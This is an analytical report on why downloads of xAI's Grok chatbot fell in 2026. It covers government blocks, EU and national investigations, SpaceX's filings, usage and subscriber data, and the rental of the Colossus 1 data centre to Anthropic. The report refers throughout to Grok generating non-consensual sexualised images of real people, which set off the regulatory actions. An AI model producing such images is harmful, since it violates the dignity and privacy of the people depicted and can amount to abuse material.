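In response to Grok's images, some governments blocked the chatbot, some ordered X or xAI to change it, and many opened investigations. Only a block directly keeps people from using Grok, and only in the country that imposes it. An order to change a feature can make the app less attractive but leaves it available. An investigation does not itself prevent downloads, but it can pressure the company long before it leads to a fine.

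### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia on 11 January. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Philippines followed on 16 January. All three governments restored access after X or xAI promised changes.

| Country | Start | End | Length | Stated ground | What the company promised |
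|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 Jan | 1 Feb | 22 days | Violation of human rights and dignity | Stronger safeguards and limits on certain features |
| Malaysia | 11 Jan | 23 Jan | 12 days | Obscene and non-consensual images, with reference to Section 233 | Preventive and security measures |
| Philippines | 16 Jan | 21 Jan | 5 days | Several laws, including the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 | An end to image manipulation |

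Indonesia's communication ministry blocked Grok over what it called a "serious violation of human rights and dignity", according to Nangoy's *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (2026). MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports that X Corp. later gave the ministry a written commitment to technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and procedures for handling incidents. The ministry announced the return of access on 1 February, on condition that X met these commitments. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that the ministry had only begun to process the restoration by then, so some users may have waited a little longer.

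Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X Corp. on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January (Yusof, 2026, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*). It wanted safeguards against content that could break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene and grossly offensive material online (TechNode Global, 2026). After the block, it appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings (The Sun Malaysia, *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*).

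X's representatives met Malaysia's regulator and communications ministry on 21 January, and the block ended two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*. The regulator relied on X's confirmation that the required measures were in place, and Bernama reported that the regulator would keep monitoring the service. The regulator's statement said the restriction applied to "the Grok application on the X platform", so it is unclear how far the block affected the separate app that AppMagic counts.

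BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* reports that internet providers in the Philippines blocked Grok's own platform and website, but people could still use Grok inside X, where the public image threads had appeared. Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* reports that the country's technology department cited several laws for the block. A department official said the block could end once safeguards were in place.

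xAI made its broadest promise in the Philippines. The country's cybercrime centre said the company had told it that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions* (Darang, 2026) reports that several agencies then carried out a joint technical assessment. xAI cannot have made the promised change worldwide, because it was still offering its image tool in March, when it restricted the tool to paying users.

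### Orders and the new EU ban

India and Brazil set deadlines in January for removing or stopping such images, but neither country blocked Grok. India is one of Grok's two largest markets, so a block there could have visibly reduced worldwide downloads.

The EU has since amended the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It also covers general chatbots that lack adequate safeguards, as Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. For these chatbots, it applies only to the part of the system that makes the forbidden images, so Grok could lose its image tool in the EU and keep the rest.

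National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Apple's App Store and Google Play how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. The law came seven months after the end of April, so it can't explain that month's low total. It does give the EU a more direct way to act on image tools.

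### The EU's case under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January 2026. It had already ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year (CADE, *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*). The order did not require any changes to the chatbot.

The duties at issue concern "systemic risks", which are harms that arise from the design or use of the whole service. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two questions about Grok. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious damage to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised". The second is whether X sent the Commission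 a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform, as the law requires for changes with a critical impact on a platform's risks.

At the same time, it widened an investigation it had opened in December 2023 into how X recommends posts to include X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. That switch has little to do with the sexualised images.

X's risk reports are likely to be important evidence. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports under the DSA, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that X and xAI offer Grok in three variants, and concluded that X should have assessed it because it is either part of X's service or a "related system". If the Commission disagrees about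 some of the variants, X's duties could be narrower than the public debate has assumed. The case concerns Grok's functions inside X, so an eventual decision might require little of the separate app.

The Commission can request information, interview people and carry out inspections. It can accept binding commitments from X or decide that X has broken the law. Mann (2026) reports in *EC probes Grok, X* that it can also impose interim measures if X doesn't make meaningful adjustments. The limits that X introduced in January therefore weakened the case for interim measures.

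The European Commission's recent case against Meta shows the usual next steps. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a company that receives preliminary findings can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission also consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a final decision only after these steps, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

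The Grok case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026, ten months after it opened. That is not unusually long for a DSA case. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Its first fine against X followed a two-year investigation. If the Grok investigation also took two years, a decision would come in early 2028.

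Politics may also have slowed the case. According to DW, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the office of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had delayed the opening of the case. In September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to overturn the earlier fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said it would defend its decision in court.

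In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. The fine is unrelated to the images in the Grok case, though the two are sometimes confused. The plan that the Commission accepted from X in July 2026 is also unrelated to the images. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes measures on advertising records and researchers' access to data.

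### Ireland, Britain, France and the United States

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry on 17 February. The Irish regulator supervises X's use of personal data across the EU because X has its European base in Dublin. Under the EU's data protection law, a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and a company needs a lawful reason to process it. Fines for breaches can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's case suspends national regulators' powers over the same suspected breaches of the DSA, but the Irish inquiry can continue because it falls under a different law.

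Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, with the finding against Grok in June.

In Britain, Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to restrict a service in Britain. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom can begin the court process only while a breach continues. A company can therefore avoid such an order by changing its service in time, even if the earlier breach was serious.

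Ofcom can also seek an interim order before it finishes an investigation. To get one, it must show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too serious to wait, which in practice takes nearly as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggested lowering this threshold for urgent cases.

In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation and on X's handling of hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom still had serious concerns about X. Those concerns were about hate and terrorist content, so the warning was not a ruling on Grok's images. Britain's data-protection regulator has been conducting separate investigations of X and xAI since February.

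The French case is criminal. Paris prosecutors searched X's office in February, and Musk ignored their summons in April. The allegations include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, manipulation of algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Le Monde reported in March, in an article Vergnolle cites, that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. This suspicion is unproven, but proof would support the view that the scandal attracted attention and possibly downloads.

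In the United States, California's attorney general has been investigating xAI since January, and Reuters reported in April that the investigation was ongoing. The city of Baltimore has sued xAI. Vergnolle notes that other plaintiffs have accused the company of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails". A lawsuit can end in damages or a court order, but the app stays available during both lawsuits and investigations.

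### What SpaceX told investors

Reuters saw SpaceX's S-1 in April, about four weeks before it became public. In the risk section, SpaceX warned that the inquiries could lead to lawsuits and official penalties, and that it could be shut out of some markets, "which has occurred in the past". The January blocks fit this description, as does a 2024 case in Brazil, where a judge had X blocked until the company obeyed his orders. Reuters found it unclear whether a future restriction would affect SpaceX as a whole or only xAI.

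US securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and a full list gives them some protection if investors sue later, so the warning does not mean that SpaceX expected to lose markets. SpaceX was more specific about Grok's "Spicy" setting, which it said could produce "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" and attract more regulation and litigation, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The company still kept offering the setting.

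According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, SpaceX also set aside more than $500 million for litigation losses. Under US accounting rules, a company records such a reserve when it considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount, so the reserve is stronger evidence of expected costs than the list of risks. Only part of the money relates to Grok's images. Even the full $500 million is about 8% of the AI segment's $6.4 billion operating loss in 2025, so SpaceX's expected legal costs were small compared with its spending on AI.

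### How much of the fall the blocks could explain

All three blocks were in force almost entirely in January, and none applied in April. They would have reduced January's downloads but not April's, making the fall between the two months look smaller than it otherwise would have. The size of this effect is unclear because the countries' shares of Grok's downloads aren't known.

Indonesia's block covered 22 of January's 31 days, Malaysia's 12 and the Philippines' 5. Suppose that without any blocks Indonesia would have supplied 5% of January's downloads, the Philippines 2% and Malaysia 1%, and that each block prevented every installation while it lasted. Together the blocks would then have removed about 4% of the month's downloads. Without the blocks, January's total would have been 20.9 million instead of 20 million, and the fall to April would have been 60% instead of 58.5%.

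The real effect was probably smaller, because blocking connections to a service does not by itself remove its app from Apple's or Google's store. Some people may have installed Grok anyway and used it through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

A block could still have reduced April's downloads if people lost interest and did not return, but this would explain only a small part of the fall. Even if the three countries had supplied a tenth of January's downloads, or 2 million, and none in April, they would account for only 17% of the worldwide decline of 11.7 million. In reality, people there could install Grok again by April, and some of the decline would have happened without a block, as it did elsewhere.

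The blocks did not end the worldwide surge. Android installations were still far above their December level in the week between about 15 and 25 January for which AppGoblin gives a figure. Indonesia was blocking Grok throughout that week, and the other two countries were blocking it for at least part of it.

Removal from the app stores would have done much more damage, because it would have stopped new installations in every country where it applied. US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove both Grok and X. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok, but the app was still on the US iPhone chart in April. The threat may have influenced xAI's decisions, but it didn't lead to a lasting removal that could explain April's low download total.

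Governments more plausibly affected downloads by pushing the company to change Grok. X began charging for image requests after India ordered it to act, but before Indonesia imposed the first block. The stricter limits of 14 January came after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. X then offered further changes to get the blocks lifted. Official pressure may also have led to the March paywall in the app, which is more likely to have reduced downloads than the January limits. But xAI could equally have added the paywall to earn more from each user or to save computing power, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

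## Daily users, subscribers and business customers

Some figures on continued use, paid subscriptions, and use by companies and government agencies rose during the months when Grok's downloads fell. Download counts don't measure any of these.

Similarweb estimates how many people use the Grok app and website each day, and Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports its estimates for March and April. SpaceX published counts of monthly users and subscribers in the S-1, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines them. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) gives the number of users in December and attributes it to SpaceX's June filing. The Wall Street Journal article that Low reproduces includes results from the research firms Recon Analytics and Enterprise Technology Research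 (ETR). Fortune (2026) cites Ramp, a corporate-card company that tracks businesses' use of AI.

| Measure | Source | Population | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of the app | Similarweb, in Aaj News | Worldwide | Mar to Apr 2026 | 13.9 million to 12.2 million |
| Daily visits to the website | Similarweb, in Aaj News | Worldwide | Mar to Apr 2026 | 10.5 million to 9.3 million |
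| Daily use of the app | Apptopia | Worldwide | Last quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | Up 56% |
| Monthly users of Grok's AI features | EconoTimes for Dec, SpaceX for Mar | Registered users of Grok or X | Dec 2025 to Mar 2026 | About 89 million to 117 million |
| SuperGrok subscribers | SpaceX | Worldwide | 31 Dec 2025 to 31 Mar 2026 | 0.9 million to 1.9 million |
| Paid adoption | Recon Analytics, in Low | More than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI | Second quarter, 2025 to 2026 | 0.173% to 0.174% |
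| Use by companies | ETR, in Low | About 500 people, asked about their company | Mar 2026 and a year earlier | 4% to 7% |
| Business adoption | Ramp, in Fortune | Businesses | Reported June 2026 | 3% |

### Why downloads and users can move in opposite directions

Monthly downloads count the people who install a product during a month, while the number of users includes everyone who still uses it, whenever they installed it. The number of users grows as long as more people join than leave, so downloads can fall for some time before the number of users does. How soon that happens depends on churn, the share of users in one period who don't return in the next.

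The numbers in this example are invented. An app starts the year with 40 million users and loses a quarter of its users every month. Everyone who downloads the app becomes a user that month, and monthly downloads fall from 20 million in January to 8 million in April.

| Month (invented figures, in millions) | Users at start | Users who leave | New installations | Users at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
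| January | 40.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| February | 50.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 52.5 |
| March | 52.5 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 50.4 |
| April | 50.4 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 45.8 |

In February, downloads fall by a quarter, but the app still gains 2.5 million users. It starts losing users in March, but at the end of April it still has more than at the start of the year. It would have needed 12.6 million downloads to avoid losing users in April.

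People who installed Grok out of curiosity in January were probably more likely to stop using it than people who had used it for a year. Some people install an app and never open it, while others come back after a break, which adds a user but no download.

Grok's downloads in April 2026 were close to the monthly average for 2025, but Aaj News reports that daily app users were 83.5% higher than in April 2025, which implies growth from about 6.6 million to 12.2 million. Daily users still fell by about 12% from March to April. In the United States they fell from about 1.4 million to 1.1 million. Aaj News gives this as a 15.6% decline, though the rounded figures work out to 21%.

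Grok was keeping more of its users before April. Apptopia found that churn among US users fell from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026. Churn among "power users", the 10% of users who spend the most time in the app, fell from 21% to about 15%, and their average daily time doubled to nearly two hours. But 36% is still high. X's churn was 20% in the same quarter, after rising for two years. An app that loses more than a third of its users from one period to the next needs many new ones, so a long fall in downloads is more serious for Grok than it would be for X.

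Apptopia's churn figures end in March, so they can't show whether people began leaving faster in April. The 56% rise it reported in worldwide daily use is a quarterly comparison, as is its figure for downloads, so both could hide a decline that had begun by March.

### What SpaceX counts as a monthly user

SpaceX's figure of 117 million monthly users is more than eight times Similarweb's estimate of daily app users in March, largely because it is a much broader measure. SpaceX counts registered users who interacted with Grok or X at least once in 30 days, through an app or a web browser. It uses sign-in data to avoid counting anyone twice, and calls the result an estimate. It then uses the source of requests to its servers to identify which of them used Grok's AI features. Someone who asks Grok one question under a post on X can therefore count as a monthly user without installing the Grok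 app.

Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in March, about 21% of whom used Grok. Social Media Today gives this percentage as the share of X users who use Grok, but the 550 million includes people who use only Grok, so the share among X users is probably a little lower.

Many of the 117 million probably use Grok inside X. Apptopia found that only 5% of X's US users also used the separate Grok app, up from 2% three quarters earlier. Over the same period, the share of Grok app users who also used X fell from 63% to 46%. The app was increasingly attracting people from outside X, so use of the app and use of Grok inside X may not rise and fall together.

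Monthly users of Grok's AI features rose 31% between December and March. The combined audience grew much less, from 520 million to 550 million, according to Social Media Today. If the share using Grok had stayed at December's 17%, Grok would have had only about 94 million monthly users in March. Most of the increase therefore came from a larger share of the audience using Grok.

This growth is consistent with the decline Similarweb measured. SpaceX's two counts cover the last 30 days of December and of March, so they leave out the January peak and end before April. Grok could have had more monthly users in January or February than in March. If the number fell in April at the same rate as Similarweb's count of daily app users, Grok would have had about 103 million monthly users that month, well above December's figure.

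### Subscribers and revenue

SpaceX had about 6.3 million paying subscribers across Grok and X at the end of March. About 1.9 million of them paid for SuperGrok or one of its variants, more than twice the 0.9 million at the end of December. X's subscribers rose only from 4.1 million to 4.4 million, even though X had made image requests a paid feature in January.

SuperGrok's growth partly reflects a wider range of plans. The March total includes SuperGrok Lite, a basic tier that is not in December's total. Grok plans in the US start at $10 a month, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, compared with $30 for standard SuperGrok. The March paywall on the image tool may also have prompted some last-minute subscriptions. The filing does not separate these effects.

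SpaceX reported in its filing that subscription revenue from X and Grok combined rose by $365 million from 2024 to 2025. That figure is not Grok's annual revenue, and it doesn't show total subscription revenue or how much came from Grok.

Subscription revenue from X and Grok rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The increase is apparently relative to the same quarter of 2025, since the filing compares quarters that way, and it is nearly twice the average quarterly gain in 2025. But advertising sales fell by $100 million, so the AI segment's total revenue grew by only $91 million.

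Even the larger subscriber base brings in little compared with SpaceX's other AI business. If all 1.9 million subscribers paid the standard $30 a month, they would bring in about $57 million, while Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

Fortune divides 1.9 million subscribers by 117 million users and finds that 1.6% of Grok's users pay, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's in 2025. This rough comparison is fair, but it may understate how many people pay for Grok, because some may buy X's Premium plans for fuller access to the chatbot. If all 6.3 million subscribers used Grok, 5.4% of its users would be paying for access in some form. The true share is probably between 1.6% and 5.4%, because many people subscribe to X for other reasons.

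### What Recon Analytics' 0.174% means

Recon Analytics surveyed more than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI about the products they pay for. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% said they paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. More than 6% paid for ChatGPT.

If all 260,000 people answered in that one quarter, 0.174% is about 450 respondents, and the change from 0.173% is about three people. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.16% to 0.19%, so the survey is too imprecise to show whether paid adoption rose or fell slightly, or stayed the same.

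The uncertainty would be greater if the 260,000 answers came from several quarters. Spread evenly over five quarters, they would give 52,000 respondents in each, of whom only about 90 paid for Grok. The number of paying users could then have grown by 25% without the survey reliably detecting it. A flat percentage can also hide growth if more Americans used AI in 2026 than in 2025, because the same 0.174% would then represent more paying customers.

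News articles have sometimes misread the figure. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* calls it Grok's "paid conversion", which normally means the share of a product's own users who pay. Recon Analytics divided Grok's paying users by everyone in the survey, including people who had never used Grok. If, hypothetically, 5% of respondents used Grok, the share of Grok users who paid would be about 3.5% (0.174% ÷ 5%).

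The Next Web also says that Grok's paid conversion rate is a fifth of ChatGPT's, while it is about a third according to Fortune's calculation. Grok's paid adoption, a different measure, is less than a thirtieth of ChatGPT's, according to Recon Analytics' figures.

The flat survey result is harder to reconcile with the doubling of SuperGrok subscribers. Recon Analytics compares spring 2025 with spring 2026 in the US, while SpaceX compares December with March worldwide. Much of the growth may have come from outside the US, or from people who took up the cheaper plan. Some US subscribers may also have cancelled in the second quarter, after SpaceX made its count.

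### Companies and federal agencies

In ETR's March survey, 7% of about 500 respondents said their company was using Grok and planned to continue, up from 4% a year earlier. Claude rose from 21% to 48% and Gemini from 27% to 40%. If the earlier survey also had 500 respondents, Grok's increase was about 15 people, only just more than sampling error could explain, but the gap between Grok and its rivals is far too large to be sampling error. ETR's chief strategist, Erik Bradley, told the Journal that Grok was barely growing within large organisations.

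Ramp's figure for xAI is even lower, at 3%. Ramp may count different kinds of companies, so the lower figure doesn't show that business use fell between March and June. Both firms found little business use of Grok.

The weakness matters because companies have been quickly adopting AI coding assistants, which account for much of the recent revenue growth at Grok's rivals. Guillermo Rauch, whose company Vercel hosts AI agents, told the Journal that developers often switch models quickly and might turn to Grok if a new version performed better. Such switching would make it easier for Grok to gain customers but harder to keep them.

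xAI had an unusually cheap way into the US government. In September 2025 it agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, to offer them Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 18 months. Each agency would pay $0.42. But Reuters reported in May 2026 that the agreement had not led to the kind of adoption that OpenAI and Anthropic were achieving, according to The Next Web.

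Federal agencies were slow to adopt Grok even at 42 cents, so price is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. The consumer group Public Citizen had twice asked the White House budget office to suspend federal use of Grok, citing racist, antisemitic and false answers. Security concerns may also have slowed adoption. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Defense Department's decision to give Grok access to classified systems despite concerns at the GSA and the National Security Agency. Still, that decision means Grok had at least one important federal customer.

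It is hard to judge the effect of January's scandal from these business and government figures. Grok's share in ETR's survey was already very low a year earlier and rose slightly afterwards. Grok had few business customers before its consumer downloads peaked, so losing them can't explain much of the later fall in downloads.

### Whether rivals' growth explains Grok's fall in rank

In January, Grok had more daily app users worldwide than any other AI chatbot except ChatGPT. By April, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had overtaken it, and it was fifth. Aaj News gives Similarweb's figures for most of these products.

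| Product | App users per day, March | App users per day, April | Website visits per day, March | Website visits per day, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | | 244.9 million | | 183.7 million |
| Claude | 16 million | 23 million | 19.8 million | 27.5 million |
| Gemini | 12.4 million | 14.8 million | 83.7 million | 92.1 million |
| Grok | 13.9 million | 12.2 million | 10.5 million | 9.3 million |

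Claude had already passed Grok by March, and Gemini passed it in April. Both would have been ahead in April even if Grok had kept all 13.9 million of its March users, so their growth alone was enough to move Grok down two of the three places it lost. Even if Gemini had not grown, Grok's decline would have put it behind Gemini, though by only 0.2 million users. Grok lost the remaining place to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had between 12.2 million and 13.9 million users in April, Grok would have stayed ahead of it by keeping its March users.

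Rank alone can't show whether Grok's users left for competitors, because an app can drop several places without losing anyone. US usage data offer a better test. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia's estimate that Grok's share of US chatbot app use had reached a record 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that Claude's share of daily users rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while Gemini's stayed near 25% and ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%.

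Claude's share rose by 11.6 percentage points, while ChatGPT's fell by 7.2 and the remaining apps, including Grok, lost about four points between them. Much of Claude's gain in share therefore came from ChatGPT, though many people use more than one chatbot and may have added Claude without giving up another. If Grok had accounted for all of the remaining apps' loss, its share would have fallen from about 15% to 11%.

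The April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Claude's February share of daily users at roughly 4%. By April its share was 13.1%, while Gemini's was about 25% in both months. The total number of daily users across all the US apps grew by 3.8% over the same period. For every 100 daily users in February, the apps other than Claude and Gemini would have had 71, falling to about 64 by April, a drop of about 10%.

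Grok's US decline of 15.6% in one month was considerably larger. The percentages come from different firms, whose estimates of Grok's size differ widely. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT had 20 times as many daily app users as Grok worldwide in April, whereas Apptopia estimates that it had only three times as many in the US in January. Still, a general loss of users to Claude and Gemini doesn't explain why Grok apparently did worse than the other apps. The March paywall and the departure of people who had come for the January image trend are plausible additional causes.

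Competition can help explain Grok's weak spring, but it doesn't explain the first part of the fall in downloads well. Grok's downloads were probably falling before the end of January, when Claude still had less than 2% of daily US app users. Claude's large gain came later, when its daily users rose 167% during March, according to Apptopia.

Grok's position changed less on the web, where its share of chatbot traffic stayed at about 3% over the year and its visits in April were 42.4% higher than a year earlier, according to The Decoder. Gemini's share rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to nearly 8%, mostly as ChatGPT lost share. Similarweb's data in The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* show that Claude passed Grok and DeepSeek in a single month. These traffic shares exclude phone apps and use of Grok inside X.

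Grok also had a narrower audience than its largest rivals. In February, 82% of its weekly US app users were men, compared with 50% for ChatGPT and 45% for Gemini, according to Apptopia. The male share had been falling, so the January scandal probably didn't cause the imbalance. The imbalance suggests that Grok had fewer likely new users than those rivals when the surge ended.

### Usage figures in autumn 2026

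Few figures have been published on Grok's users in autumn 2026. On 11 November, EconoTimes was still reporting SpaceX's total of 117 million for March. Gerut reports third-quarter results, but the AI segment's revenue covers much more than Grok. AppSprint's October download estimate doesn't measure continued use. It is therefore uncertain whether Grok's daily use kept falling after April or recovered.

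## Computing power rented to competitors

On 6 May 2026, after three months of falling downloads, SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1, the data centre xAI had built to train Grok, to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would use all of the centre's capacity, which includes more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. It needed the capacity because its own computers could not meet demand for Claude. On the same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for most paying customers.

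Two weeks later, the S-1 gave the price and showed that the deal was larger than Anthropic had announced. Anthropic would also get capacity at Colossus II, a newer site in Memphis. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. Either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

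*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, the capacity was about 325,000 chips and neither side could give notice in the first three months. The full fee works out to about $3,850 per chip per month.

Musk called the deal a 180-day lease, which The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* contrasts with the S-1's date of May 2029. Both can be accurate, because the deal could end after about 180 days (three months plus 90 days' notice) but would run no later than May 2029 unless renewed. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computers back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He also said SpaceX could reclaim them if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but Roytburg (2026), in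 *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contains that right.

### Training a model and answering its users

To train a model, engineers split one calculation across many thousands of chips. The chips exchange results after each step, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. For inference, the work of answering users, a small group of chips runs the finished model, and different groups can handle different requests without waiting for each other. Slow connections and a mixture of old and new chips therefore hamper training far more than inference.

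SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three sites working as one, but Colossus 1 had two problems, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). It was more than 10 miles from the other two sites, and ageing network equipment worsened the delays between them. It also held several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites mostly used a single generation, Blackwell.

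Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which counted roughly 150,000 H100 chips, 50,000 of the similar H200 and 20,000 of the newer GB200. Mirae also reported that xAI was getting only 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. Chips that are busy training also spend time waiting for data, so the figure doesn't mean that 89% of them stood idle.

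The mixture of chips inside Colossus 1 can explain only a small part of the gap between 11% and 40%. If a GB200 works three times as fast as the older chips and every chip gets an equal share of the work, the GB200s have to wait for the older chips to finish. The site then does the work of 220,000 older chips instead of the 260,000 it could in theory, a loss of about 15%.

Linking Colossus 1 to a newer site could do much more harm. If the newer site had 200,000 of the fast chips, it could do the work of 600,000 older chips alone. If it were linked to Colossus 1 and its chips were held to the slower pace, the two sites would do the work of only 420,000. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving the slower chips less work, but the example shows why SpaceX might train faster without its older data centre.

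This arithmetic fits Ludlow's account that the main difficulty was connecting the sites. It gives less support to the Tom's Hardware headline's claim that Colossus 1 could not be used to train Grok at all. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as writing that SpaceXAI "had already moved training" to Colossus II, which implies that the company had trained earlier models elsewhere, presumably at Colossus 1.

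### Why SpaceX had computers to spare

Many outsiders thought there was capacity to rent out because Grok had too few users. In The Information, Martin Peers called this the simplest explanation, since companies with leading AI models normally need all the capacity they can get. Roytburg wrote that Grok hadn't filled Colossus 1. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) quoted the investment strategist Cory Johnson as saying in August that SpaceX had capacity to rent because Grok had not impressed in a competitive market. These are reasonable inferences from the deal, but they aren't reports of how busy the machines were.

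SpaceX presented the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" while it trained its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. This is consistent with Ludlow's report, though the S-1 excerpt describing the agreement does not mention the technical problems.

The technical problems and the move to Colossus II explain why SpaceX could do without Colossus 1 for training, but not why it didn't keep the site to serve Grok's users. The hardware was suitable for that, and Anthropic wanted it largely to serve Claude's subscribers. If Grok had been short of capacity, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep at least part of the site, so limited demand for Grok is probably part of the reason it didn't.

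Demand for Grok could grow and still fall short of SpaceX's computing capacity. SpaceX reported that its AI computing capacity rose from 0.3 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2025 to 1 gigawatt a year later. Grok's daily app users grew by 83.5% in the year to April, so the company was adding computers much faster than Grok was adding users. The 12% fall in daily app users between March and April could hardly have emptied a data centre that made up about 30% of SpaceX's capacity.

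The price also mattered. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic's full fee comes to $15 billion. SpaceX could therefore have gained by renting out chips even if some were in use for Grok.

SpaceX may have given up some existing use of Grok to make room for Anthropic. SpaceXAI withdrew several older Grok models with less than two weeks' notice, and Willison asked whether it had been running them on Colossus 1. One developer complained of having just paid to move a project to Grok 4.1 Fast, which had come out only in November. But Willison only raised the possibility, and the company could have withdrawn the models for other reasons.

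SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public. Analysts told Roytburg that a well-known AI customer would help SpaceX present itself to investors as a cloud company, which stock markets value more highly than a rocket company. This helps explain why the deal came in May, but SpaceX still needed spare machines to make it. The best test of how much low demand mattered would be the number of Colossus 1's chips that were running Grok for users in April.

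### Google and the larger Anthropic contracts

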